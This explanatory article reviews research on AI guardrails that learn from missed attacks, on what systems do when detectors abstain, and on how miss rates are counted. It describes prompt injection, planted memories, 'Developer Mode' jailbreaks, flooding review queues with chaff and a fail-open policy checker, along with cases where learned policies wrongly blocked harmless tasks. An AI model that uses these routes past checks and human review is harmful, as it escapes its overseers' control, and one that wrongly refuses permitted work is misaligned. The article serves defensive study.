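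The pattern writer must first find the tool call that did the harm. According to its prompt, this is usually not the last call in the record, because agents often check or clean up afterwards. It must then identify the part of the call that made it dangerous, which in the stress-test attack would be the part that stops antclawguard. If the harm was in the agent's written answer and not in a tool call, the pattern writer must write no pattern, which the prompt describes as "a correct and expected answer". It also must not base patterns on the benchmark's own folder names, which harmless tasks share.

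The pattern writer can abstain more easily because another component can handle attacks that depend on meaning. Ruan and colleagues don't report how often the pattern writer returned an empty list.

They tested the resulting rules on held-out attacks of four kinds. The table shows the share that succeeded.

| Attack | No added defence | Patterns only | Policy text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
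| Harmful request from the user | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Instructions hidden in outside content | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Instructions planted in memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Compromised plug-in or skill | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |

Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat different figures for the combined version (15.4%, 1.0%, 6.7% and 10.2%), but with either set, policy text provided most of the protection against three of the four kinds of attack. Patterns worked about as well as policy text only against planted memories.

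Two of the published cases show how patterns and policy text can each fail. In one, an attacker asked the agent to list all programs that run with elevated privileges and called it a security audit. A pattern for the search command blocked the request. The policy text failed because it made an exception for authorised defenders, and the agent accepted the attacker's claim to be one. In the other case, an attacker asked for a software package that would steal cloud passwords. The policy text led the agent to refuse, but the pattern missed the attack because it looked for two suspicious terms on the same line, and the malicious code had them on different lines.

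The pattern writer was allowed to return an empty list, but it still produced 97 patterns in five rounds for attacks that spread a harmful aim over several messages. The success rate of the attacks used to write the patterns fell from 36.6% to 23.2%, but the rate for held-out attacks fell only from 28.9% to 26.5%. Most of the patterns seem to have been too narrow to help against new attacks.

On harmless tasks, agents with the new rules scored 91–97%, much the same as without them, but there were only 25 such tasks and none involved an attack. When Ruan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the rules for the planted-memory attacks, agents still scored 95% on harmless tasks, but their score on users' tasks during attacks fell to 7%, from 58% with no added defence. These rules were evidently far too broad, and testing on harmless tasks alone would not have revealed this.

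### Rules written after an incident

Xiao and colleagues begin with checks in plain language, such as whether "a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected directory". After a relevant tool call, the agent inspects its environment to decide whether this has happened. If it has, the agent repairs what it can, ends the task and writes a new rule for future plans. In the paper's example, an agent copies a system file of user accounts into a working folder. It then deletes the copy and writes a rule against all plans that copy files from system directories into user folders, not just plans that copy this file.

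The drawback is that the system never prevents the first incident. An agent can delete a copied file, but it can't take back one that it has posted online. And if an attack causes a kind of harm that nobody has written a check for, the agent carries on and writes no rule.

Xiao and colleagues ran the same set of tasks three times, adding or refining rules after each incident.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Rules at the end |
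|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 100 | 54, 6, 0 | 9 |
| Household tasks | 100 | 67, 5, 2 | 11 |
| Web browsing | 50 | 8, 1, 0 | 6 |

Nine rules prevented 54 incidents, so each must cover several tasks. But the tasks were the same in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rules would work on held-out attacks. It also doesn't show whether the rules were too broad, because a rule that blocked every plan would have reduced the incidents to zero too.

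The tests on harmless tasks don't settle this. The system raised no false alarms on 50 household tasks and 35 browsing tasks. The household tasks were a fair challenge because they closely resembled dangerous ones. One asked the agent to put a potato in a microwave, where the dangerous version had a fork. The browsing agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks, so many of the others may not have got far enough to trigger a false alarm. More importantly, Xiao and colleagues report how many tasks the system wrongly flagged as incidents, but not how often the newly written rules blocked a harmless plan.

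Some evidence suggests that they would. In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues had a language model write the initial checks instead of a developer, and they found both kinds of error. A check for a metal fork in a microwave missed other dangerous objects, while a check for whether a microwave "may cause a fire hazard" was so vague that it increased false alarms. They recommend that a person review such rules before use.

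### Policies with a stated scope

Le and colleagues have a language model read the full record of each session after it ends. If the model judges the session harmful, the system writes up to three policies. Each policy states when it applies, what signs to look for, how to respond and what went wrong in the original session. The system can merge a new policy with an existing one or place it under a more general policy that covers several variants. For each new request, the system retrieves the three most relevant policies, along with the more general ones above them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.

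One policy covers users who ask the agent to play a version of itself in "Developer Mode". It applies only when the user tells the agent to ignore its guidelines and then asks for something it would normally refuse. Every policy comes with a general instruction that role-play, urgency or coded language is not enough reason to refuse. A policy should have no effect on requests outside its scope, even though the agent has read it.

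The scope matters because the retrieval step may not filter out much. In one test, the system added policies learned from attacks to all 250 harmless prompts. The agent refused only four more prompts, raising the refusal rate from 2.4% to 4.0%. In a test with harmless agent tasks, refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%.

Each benchmark started with no policies, and the system could learn from an attack only after the session ended. Every attack was therefore new when it arrived, but could closely resemble earlier ones. On AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks fell from 49% to 0.4%, and the score on harmless tasks did not change. Repetition among the attacks may explain much of that drop. The published examples from AgentDojo and a related benchmark use the same fake message from a user called Emma Johnson, and one policy could cover many attacks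 of that form. On a set of more complex business and coding tasks, where the system also checked each tool call, hidden instructions still succeeded 19–26% of the time, down from 79–90%.

Le and colleagues came closest to a held-out test when they stopped the system from learning after the first 100 harmful requests. Over the whole run, 13.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 23.4% with no defence and 9.4% when the system kept learning. The early policies therefore helped with later requests, although these totals include the first 100. They acknowledge that the system may do worse on attacks that differ a lot from past failures, because it may not retrieve a relevant policy.

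A mistaken judgement can also lead the system to write bad policies. Some harmless tasks included a step that looks harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The model misclassified these sessions as harmful, and the system wrote policies that blocked similar harmless tasks. The average score was 63.1% when the system kept learning during the harmless tasks and 64.7% when it used a fixed set of policies. Testing new policies on a collection of harmless sessions, as CAITLYN does with its five samples, might have caught some of these bad policies.

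Such errors don't necessarily build up over time. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* also stores rules learned from successful attacks, and it reports no increase in refusals of harmless prompts as its collection grew. Like scoped policies, its rules apply selectively.

A defender can also retrain the classifier instead of writing rules. The production guardrail in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* does this. It adapts to a new threat in 16–24 hours with about two hours of human work, and it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues' agents took 36 to 94 seconds on average to write a rule. A rule is also easier to correct, because an operator can read it and withdraw it if it blocks harmless requests, whereas a retrained classifier may have to be trained again.

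## What happens after a system abstains

When a detector abstains on an input, the surrounding system must still handle that input until a new rule or a retrained classifier is ready. The five common default actions differ in whom they burden.

| Default action | Who bears the cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (fail open) | Whoever a missed attack harms | A miss does little harm or is easy to undo |
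| Block (fail closed) | Users with unusual but harmless inputs | A miss does severe or permanent harm |
| Restrict what the input can trigger | Users, who must do some steps themselves | An agent has both safe and dangerous tools |
| Pass to a stronger detector | The operator, who pays for computation, and users, who wait slightly longer | The second detector is clearly better and few inputs need it |
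| Pass to a person | The operator, who pays the reviewers, and users, who wait much longer | Cases are few and serious, and can wait |

### Allowing or blocking

Suppose one in 100 abstentions is an attack. Allowing all 100 inputs lets one attack through, and blocking them stops 99 ordinary inputs. Blocking therefore does less harm only if letting an attack through is more than 99 times as harmful as blocking an ordinary input. That is unlikely for most chatbot answers, since an explanation of lock picking, for example, gives a burglar little that isn't already in library books. It is quite likely for an AI agent that is about to delete a company's database or pay a large invoice, because the action may be irreversible. Some chatbot answers also do permanent harm, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, which can't be taken back once a user has read them.

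An operator who chooses to allow a request may not be the one it harms. If a chatbot writes the phishing email from the earlier example, the harm falls on the company whose staff receive it. But blocked users complain to the operator, so the operator has more reason to notice false alarms than misses.

Engineers mostly use the terms "fail open" and "fail closed" for checks that crash or time out, but an abstention raises the same choice between letting a request through and blocking it. Microsoft documents a content filter for hosted language models that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the user's request completes unfiltered and the response carries an error marker. An application can fail closed instead by discarding any answer with this marker, but if it ignores the marker, the user will see an unchecked answer.

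*PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks whether developers are sending confidential data to coding agents, fails closed. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an error or gives an unclear verdict. The paper's justification is that a miss exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. But an attacker who can overload such a classifier can block everyone's prompts. If it failed open, overloading it would let prompts through unchecked.

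A system can fail open even though some of its parts fail closed. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) gives an example from Gemini CLI, a coding agent. An optional component asks a language model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy, and the model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the component returns "allow". Five of its six outcomes allow the call. Two later checks would block the call if they received an error, but the component has already converted the error into an ordinary "allow". Likewise, later checks can deal with an abstention only if it reaches them as an abstention.

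### Restricting what an input can trigger

When a detector abstains on an agent's input, the system can let the agent read the input but limit what it can do. Suppose an agent is summarising a web page and the detector abstains on the page's text. The system could let the agent finish the summary but withhold its tools for sending email, making payments and running commands. If the page contained an injected instruction, the agent might still follow it, but could do much less damage.

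*AuthGuard-R* (2026) applies this idea to robots controlled by a language model. If the safety check fails for any reason, the robot is not allowed to continue its task. It can still perform a few emergency actions that its operators approved in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a safe position or asking a person for help. Blocking these actions too could leave the robot pressing on an object or a person.

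Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions similarly in its "auto mode". Anthropic says a classifier lets routine tool calls run and blocks anything "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". Users can list the code repositories and web domains they trust so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work.

A system can restrict actions in this way only if it knows what each action does, and many guardrails don't consider this. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that Llama Guard judges the command `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete every file on a computer, by the surrounding text rather than by the fact that the deletion is permanent. Restricting actions also doesn't prevent false information in an agent's answer, such as the attacker's contact address in Liang and colleagues' benchmark.

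### When the review queue fills up

If a system receives 1,000,000 inputs a day and its detector abstains on 0.5% of them, people have 5,000 cases to review each day. At two minutes per case, the reviews take about 167 hours, which would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks.

If the operator employs only ten reviewers, they can handle 2,400 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 2,600. After a week, 18,200 cases are waiting and a new one has to wait more than seven days. Nobody waits that long for a chatbot's answer, so the system effectively blocks these inputs. If the system releases any case that nobody has reviewed within the day, it allows 52% of all cases through unread. The reviewers could also keep up by spending under a minute on each case, but they would make more mistakes.

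An attacker can deliberately fill the review queue. Suppose reviewers can handle the 5,000 cases that normally arrive each day, and an attacker sends 45,000 strange but harmless messages along with ten real attacks. This adds only 4.5% to the day's traffic, but reviewers can now reach just one case in ten. If they pick cases at random, they miss about nine of the attacks. Those nine get through if the system allows unreviewed messages. Blocking unreviewed messages stops them but also blocks about 4,500 of the usual 5,000 cases.

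MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes flooding a system with inputs that raise detections, so that analysts waste time on them. It adds that attackers can do the same with agent actions that need human approval. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, warns that too many requests lead to rushed approvals. It recommends automating low-risk decisions and giving people the high-risk ones. A system can separate cases this way even when its detector has abstained, because it can still rank them by the risk of the agent's next action. Limiting the number of cases per account would also help.

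People can be poor reviewers even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't show carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, according to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 (13.6%) and the company's classifier caught 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

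With the costs used earlier (100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for a referral), referring an input to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of attacks never has the lowest expected cost. At p = 0.048, allowing and blocking each cost about 4.8 and a referral costs about 5.1. Trained analysts may do much better than people clicking through prompts while they work. What reviewers are asked to approve may also matter. Hyrax notes that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans and suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, although plans may also have more faults.

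Human review also slows agents down. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* calls it the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run at once. For these reasons, many systems send most uncertain inputs to another detector.

### Passing an input to a stronger detector

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations and converts it into a probability of harm. The model already produces these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a short piece of text), compared with about 8 billion for a separate small model.

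If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger classifier, a modified version of Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45, and stops the answer if the combined score is too high. A false alarm from the probe uses some computation but doesn't block the user, so the probe's threshold can be low.

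Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, the second stage would receive about 55,000 of every million exchanges and release about 54,500. Reviewing all 55,000 by hand at two minutes each would take over 1,800 hours.

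Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others. They paid people to look for jailbreaks, and counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
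| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the security gain is less certain because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. No jailbreak of the final system answered all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Experts outside the paid programme did find such jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

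The system can also catch an attack at more than one point, because it keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes its answer. A request split into harmless-looking pieces may pass when it arrives but become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. A disguise that escapes detection may still make the answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. There are fewer chances to catch an attack carried out through an agent's tool calls, since a single command can do all the damage.

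The first stage is the weak point because the probe escalates exchanges that look harmful rather than abstaining on unfamiliar ones. If a novel attack gets a low score, the system allows it without running the stronger classifier. CAITLYN avoids this because its language model checks every text that no rule has flagged, though this makes it slower.

An attacker can overload an automated second stage too. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes floods of ordinary requests that cause queues and delays. In the example of a million exchanges, another 55,000 suspicious ones would double the second stage's work. The operator can add computers more easily than trained reviewers at short notice, but still has to decide what happens to exchanges that time out.

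### How Sangfor updates its guardrail

Referral settles one case at a time. To handle the next attack of the same kind without a referral, the detector has to change. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how the company Sangfor does this with a system called SESG, which has been the main way of updating its guardrail since April 2026. Each update goes through five steps:

1. **Finding a threat.** SESG gives each conversation a nearest-neighbour score, based on the ten closest training examples, and groups those above the 99th percentile into clusters. Only clusters of at least 30 go to Sangfor's defensive team.
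2. **Confirming it.** If the team judges that a cluster is a new kind of harm, they write a description that separates it from legitimate requests on the same subject.
3. **Generating training data.** Several language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For gambling, a harmful example might ask for a betting strategy and a harmless one how banks detect illegal payments.
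4. **Selecting examples.** SESG discards faulty examples and tests the current guardrail eight times on each of the rest. It keeps every example that the guardrail ever gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones.
5. **Retraining.** SESG trains a new guardrail on all the data kept so far. It deploys this version if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. Otherwise it trains further or generates new data, and after two failures it hands the threat to the team.

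Clustering greatly reduces the work of human review. In a million ordinary conversations, about 10,000 would score above the 99th percentile. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 333 hours, while reviewing a few dozen clusters would take far less time.

The nearest-neighbour score finds only new kinds of harm. New disguises vary too much for reliable automatic detection, so the team collects them from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums, again with at least 30 examples of each. Even with the score, the team learns of new kinds of harm mainly from customers. For example, a bank might notice that the guardrail lets gambling requests through.

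The original guardrail caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, which was a new subject for it. On requests that ask the model to play a role, it erred in the opposite direction, catching 97% of the harmful ones but also flagging 67% of the harmless ones. After the updates for these two threats, it caught 98–99% of harmful requests and flagged under 2% of harmless ones.

An update takes 16 hours: two for the team to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, five to generate data, three to select it and six to train. Extra training adds eight hours, for a total of 24. Doing the same work by hand took 40–90 hours. None of these figures includes the time before anyone notices the threat, which could be much longer.

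SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats between April and June 2026. The remaining one was an attack in a language with little training data. SESG failed on it twice and then passed it to the defensive team. It failed because the language models that generate the examples are weak in such languages.

Updating the guardrail for one threat does little to help it with later threats. On requests disguised as mathematical symbols, its F1 score was 58% at the start and 69% after five updates for other threats. The score rose to 97% only after an update for that disguise. This kind of guardrail therefore keeps guessing badly on each new threat until someone notices the threat.

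SESG could run without human confirmation, but its developers keep this step to make the system harder to poison. Without it, an attacker could send many similar harmless messages to try to train the guardrail to block them. AdaptiveGuard has no such step. In Sangfor's tests, AdaptiveGuard's OOD score also failed to flag two of the three new kinds of harm because the requests looked ordinary.

### How Lattice looks for gaps

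*Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between detectors to find gaps in coverage. The system runs specific guardrails, each a written instruction to a language model about one kind of risk, and also applies one general safety guardrail to stored conversations. If only the general guardrail flags a conversation, the system treats it as a possible gap. A shorter account by Distyl AI, the company that built the system, also titled *Lattice* (2026), describes the general guardrail as "over-cautious", so many of these possible gaps will be false.

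Lattice then tests each possible gap. A language model infers what the user was trying to achieve and writes multi-turn variations on the conversation. Lattice labels each variation as a successful attack, a blocked attack or a false alarm. It broadens guardrails that missed attacks, narrows those that raised false alarms and writes new ones for unfamiliar patterns. If the changes lower the F1 score, Lattice restores the previous guardrails.

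Broadhurst and colleagues built the guardrails from conversations about social situations and then ran this process on 100 conversations about ethics. Lattice found 8 possible gaps, generated 24 test cases and made 5 updates, and the F1 score rose from 86% to 93%. The paper's algorithm scores the updates on the same conversations in which Lattice looked for gaps, but Distyl AI describes using a separate labelled set. If the paper's version is right, the seven-point gain may not carry over to new conversations. The data also consist of problematic everyday conversations, not jailbreak attempts.

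Lattice can miss a gap if the general guardrail makes the same mistake as the specific ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* makes this criticism too. A new kind of harm expressed in ordinary language, such as gambling in Sangfor's case, could easily pass both.

### Releasing new detections safely

A new detection can also do damage, because it may suddenly block thousands of ordinary users. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the company Cisco tries to release detections quickly without this risk. Every night, its system collects research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports from the previous 24 hours, scores them by priority and sends the highest-scoring ones to analysts. If an attack has a recognisable pattern, an analyst writes a signature for it, which then goes through three stages:

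1. The system runs the signature on all the prompts it has stored and reports what the new set of signatures flags that the old one did not.
2. In a test environment, it runs the complete guardrail, with the new signature, on a large collection of prompts.
3. It releases the signature to customers gradually. If needed, the signature first runs in "shadow" mode, where it records matches without blocking anything, as in CAITLYN's trial period.

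Cisco never changes a guardrail version once it is in use. It installs the new version beside the old one and moves customers across, so it can move them back immediately if something goes wrong. New machine-learning models take longer, from days to weeks, because retraining can change their verdicts in unexpected ways. Signatures provide protection in the meantime. Analysts' reports are also used to generate examples of the attack for training.

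Cisco's human reviewers see only some of the uncertain cases, which keeps their queue manageable. The system prioritizes detections in real customer traffic and prompts with low or borderline scores, and samples them by risk, novelty and likely effect on customers.

The priority score may put the most novel attacks last. It is

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3,

where T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E the ease of carrying out the attack. A technique that isn't on Cisco's list gets the lowest value of T. Research preprints also get a low value of S. Suppose each value runs from 0 to 5, and a preprint with S = 1 describes an easy attack (E = 4) on an important model (M = 5). If the technique is already a top priority, P is 3.5. If it is new to the list, P is only 1.8. Analysts can add reports by hand and revise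 the list, which should catch some of these cases.

Swanda and colleagues report no measurements of how soon signatures reach customers or how many attacks the signatures catch. Their framework is plausible, but it has much less evidence behind it than SESG.

### Attacks that none of these systems would notice

All three systems start from a sign that a detector has failed. SESG starts from a customer's complaint, a known new technique or a cluster of at least 30 unusual conversations. Lattice starts from an alarm from the general guardrail. Cisco usually starts from a published report, an internal finding or a suspicious score.

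Suppose an attacker sends one company's agent a single email politely asking it to change a supplier's bank details. The email resembles thousands of harmless ones, so its nearest-neighbour score is low, and one email can't form a cluster of 30. A general guardrail that checks for harmful content finds none. The attacker doesn't publish the method, and the company may take months to discover the fraud and may not connect it with the agent even then. If the attacker uses the method sparingly, the three systems may never record a miss.

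They also have difficulty finding some less targeted attacks. SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can miss an attack spread over a long conversation. Cisco can examine customers' prompts only with their permission, and otherwise has to rely on stored and generated prompts.

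## Counting and reporting missed attacks

An attack that nobody notices leaves no record, so a miss rate covers only the attacks that someone has counted. The rate also depends on which of those attacks evaluators include in the denominator and how they treat abstentions.

### Detection and coverage

Yamamoto and Katsurai's generator, which returns no rule when its checks fail, detected about 687 of 843 attack instances and issued no rule for the other 156. These counts give two detection rates:

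- 687 of 843, or 81.5%, over all attacks;
- 687 of 687, or 100%, over the attacks that received a rule.

The 100% is approximate, because Yamamoto and Katsurai say only that "almost all" of the issued rules worked. They published the 81.5%, which is the figure an operator needs to judge how well the network is protected. The 100% answers a different question, which is whether to trust a rule once the generator has issued it. Coverage connects the two:

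detection over all attacks = coverage × detection over attacks with a rule.

An overall rate of 81.5% could come from perfect rules for 81.5% of attacks and no rules for the rest, or from a rule for every attack, with 18.5% of the rules never firing. The operator knows which attacks need another defence only in the first case.

Reporting only the share of issued rules that work would reward needless abstention, because a generator that wrote one working rule and refused the other 842 attacks would score 100%. Reporting only coverage, the share of attacks that get a rule, would reward guessing. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a generator that turns each successful simulated attack into a rule for searching a company's logs. It picks a template by attack category and returns nothing if it has none. It had a template for every successful attack in the tests,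 so its coverage was 100%. Maiorano notes that a trivial template matching every category would also score 100% and would be useless.

The detection rate also depends on whether it is averaged over recordings or calculated over all connections. Ur Rehman and colleagues average their main results over malware recordings, so each recording counts equally, and separately publish results that pool the connections from all recordings. If one recording has 990 hostile connections, all caught, and another has 10, all missed, the detection rate is 50% averaged over recordings and 99% over all connections.

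### When a referred attack is a miss

When a detector refers an attack to a reviewer, evaluators can't count it as caught or missed until they know the outcome. It is a miss if the reviewer approves it, if the system releases it unread, or if it does harm before anyone looks at it. It counts as caught only if the system holds it until someone blocks it. If some attacks are still awaiting review when the test ends, evaluators can report two miss rates, one that counts them all as caught and one that counts them all as missed.

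In the earlier example, the detector passed 10 of 100 attacks and abstained on 20. If it refers those 20 to reviewers, the miss rate will be between 10% and 30%, depending on how many they catch. If they catch 18, the miss rate will be 12%. If they catch only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did with dangerous commands, they will let about 17 through, bringing it to about 27%.

*AgentTrust* describes a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they run and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get "allow" or "warn", because an action with a warning still runs. A dangerous action sent to review never counts as a miss, whatever the reviewer decides. That is a fair way to score the guardrail alone, but the whole system may miss more, because a reviewer may approve a dangerous action.

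### Testing rules on the attacks they came from

Maiorano first tested the generated rules by taking a keyword from each rule, putting it in a log entry and checking whether the rule fired. All 15 fired. Maiorano calls this test "self-referential" and says it shows only that the test software works. The rules for prompt injection and jailbreaks performed very differently when tested on other people's prompts.

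| Prompts | Rules and software | Prompts that triggered a rule |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests | Original rules, simple text matching | 0 of 50 |
| Same | Rewritten rules, simple text matching | 30 of 50 |
| Same | Rewritten rules, working log-search engine | 15 of 50 |
| HarmBench, another public set | Rewritten rules, working log-search engine | 7 of 50 |

The original rules looked for typical jailbreak phrases such as "DAN mode", but AdvBench consists of plainly worded requests. The zero result therefore reflects both weak rules and a mismatch between the rules and AdvBench. The self-referential test had revealed neither problem.

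Maiorano then rewrote the rules, adding terms such as "identity theft" and "malware". Because the failure on AdvBench prompted the rewrite, those 50 prompts were no longer a clean test of the rules. HarmBench is a better test of how the rules handle new prompts, although it covers some subjects they were never meant for. With only 50 prompts, a result of 14% is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 27%.

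The same experiment produced a misleading false positive rate. Eight rules for web attacks flagged none of 50 ordinary web requests, but Maiorano explains that converting the rules for the search engine had broken them, so they could not fire on anything. Without that explanation, a reader might have taken the 0% as a sign of precise rules. A false positive rate should therefore appear alongside a detection rate from the same set-up.

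### Patching before the test

AgentTrust's developer wrote 630 test scenarios after freezing the guardrail's rules. When a scenario exposed a missing rule, the developer added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The guardrail then gave the right verdict in 96.7% of scenarios, or 95.4% according to another table. *AgentTrust* discloses the patching and says the result is not "zero-shot", meaning it doesn't measure performance on unseen attacks.

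A score measured after patching mainly shows that the patches work on the attacks that prompted them. Suppose a detector misses 60 of 300 attacks and its developers fix 50 of those misses. The miss rate on this test falls from 20% to 3.3%, but the detector might still miss nearly 60 of 300 new attacks of different kinds. To measure performance on novel attacks, developers can publish the score from the first run or write new scenarios after patching.

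Rules can also improve a test score without being useful elsewhere. AgentTrust has four optional rules that match made-up web addresses, such as evil.com, from its separate 300-scenario benchmark. These rules raise accuracy on that benchmark from 95.0% to 97.0%. The developer uses 95.0% as the headline result because nobody would load these rules in practice.

Accuracy is a poor guide to misses even on a clean test. On the 630 scenarios, AgentTrust's rules alone missed 6.4% of the 344 dangerous actions, or about 22. Having a language model review everything the rules hadn't blocked cut the misses to 0.3%, or about one, but lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 90.5%. An operator who chose by accuracy would therefore pick the rules alone, which missed about 20 times as many dangerous actions. False alarms on the 188 safe actions rose only from about four to nine, so most of the new errors must have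 been other disagreements with the expected verdict, such as blocking an action that called for a warning.

### Old attacks in the average

Evaluators often set aside a random tenth of their data for testing. If many prompts come from the same templates, the test set contains near-copies of the training data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that one classifier was 100% accurate on a random split, in which 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Its accuracy was 75.5% when three types of attack were absent from training and made up most of the test attacks.

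Holding out an entire collection of prompts is another strict test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on 18 collections scored 8.0 to 16.5 AUROC points higher under ordinary cross-validation than when each collection was held out in turn. One reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from, and one trained to do this was right 96.6% of the time. If a collection contains only attacks, a classifier can label every prompt in it correctly just by recognising the collection's style.

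Choosing a new threshold for each test set can also hide misses, because the choice relies on labels that an operator wouldn't have. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation that avoids this by using one threshold, fixed at a low false positive rate, for every collection. The evaluation also removes duplicates across collections.

An overall detection rate can hide poor performance on novel attacks, even when those attacks were properly held out. Suppose a detector catches 891 of 900 familiar attacks and 20 of 100 novel ones. Its overall detection rate is 91.1%, although it missed 80% of the novel attacks. Adding another 9,000 familiar attacks, caught at the same rate as the first 900, would raise the overall rate to 98.2% with no change to the detector. An average over novel attacks alone can also mislead, because results can differ between attack families. In CAITLYN, Liang and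 colleagues' rules caught every held-out attack in some families and made no difference in others.

A test also can't reveal missed attacks of a kind it doesn't contain. AgentTrust has a component that undoes disguises in commands, such as letters written as numeric codes. Turning it off left the miss rate on the 300-scenario benchmark unchanged at 5.4%, because that benchmark has few disguised commands. On the 630 scenarios, about 95 of which involve disguises, the miss rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

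### The held-out test of ADÉ

In *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) tested ADÉ, a language-model system at their company, Sublime Security, that writes rules for catching malicious email. They held out human-written rules instead of attacks, removing one rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base and giving ADÉ a single email that the rule would have caught. They then compared ADÉ's new rule with the removed one on about 45,000 emails.

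| Target of the rule | Malicious emails caught, human rule | Malicious emails caught, ADÉ's rule | Score, human rule | Score, ADÉ's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notices | 304 | 6 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 35 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Scripts hidden in an image file | 276 | 239 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Impersonation of the company Coinbase | 33 | 116 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
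| All 11 published pairs | 3,345 | 740 | | |

The score averages two shares of the emails a rule flags: the share that are malicious, and the share that are malicious and caught by no other rule. Missing attacks does not lower either share. ADÉ's voicemail rule therefore outscored the human one even though it caught 6 malicious emails and the human rule caught 304.

Across all 11 pairs, ADÉ's rules caught 22% as many malicious emails as the human rules. They also raised fewer false alarms (16, compared with 66), but only because they flagged fewer emails. About 98% of the emails each set flagged were malicious. The 22% is not quite a detection rate, because ADÉ's rules may have caught different emails from the human rules, and two rules can flag the same email.

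Bertiger and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven, since ADÉ worked from one email and the human authors worked from a large collection. They leave misses out of the score because nobody had defined what each of ADÉ's rules should catch. The emails that the removed rule caught could serve as a partial definition, so the share of them that ADÉ's rule also caught would be a useful measure.

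The paper lists 18 rules for the test and gives results for 11. If ADÉ failed to write a usable rule in any of the other seven cases, the published totals leave out those failures. A rate calculated only over issued rules similarly leaves out cases where the generator produced no rule.

### Auditing what the detector allowed

Missed attacks are harder to count in live traffic than in a test set, because live traffic has no labels. Analysts look at what a detector flags, so they find its false alarms. They have little reason to look at what it allows, so they learn of a miss only if someone traces harm back to it. Bertiger and colleagues write that security teams rarely count misses in practice because misses are so hard to track.

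A random audit can put an upper limit on the number. Auditors draw some of the allowed inputs at random and examine each one carefully. If a share p of all allowed inputs are attacks, the chance that n checks find none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

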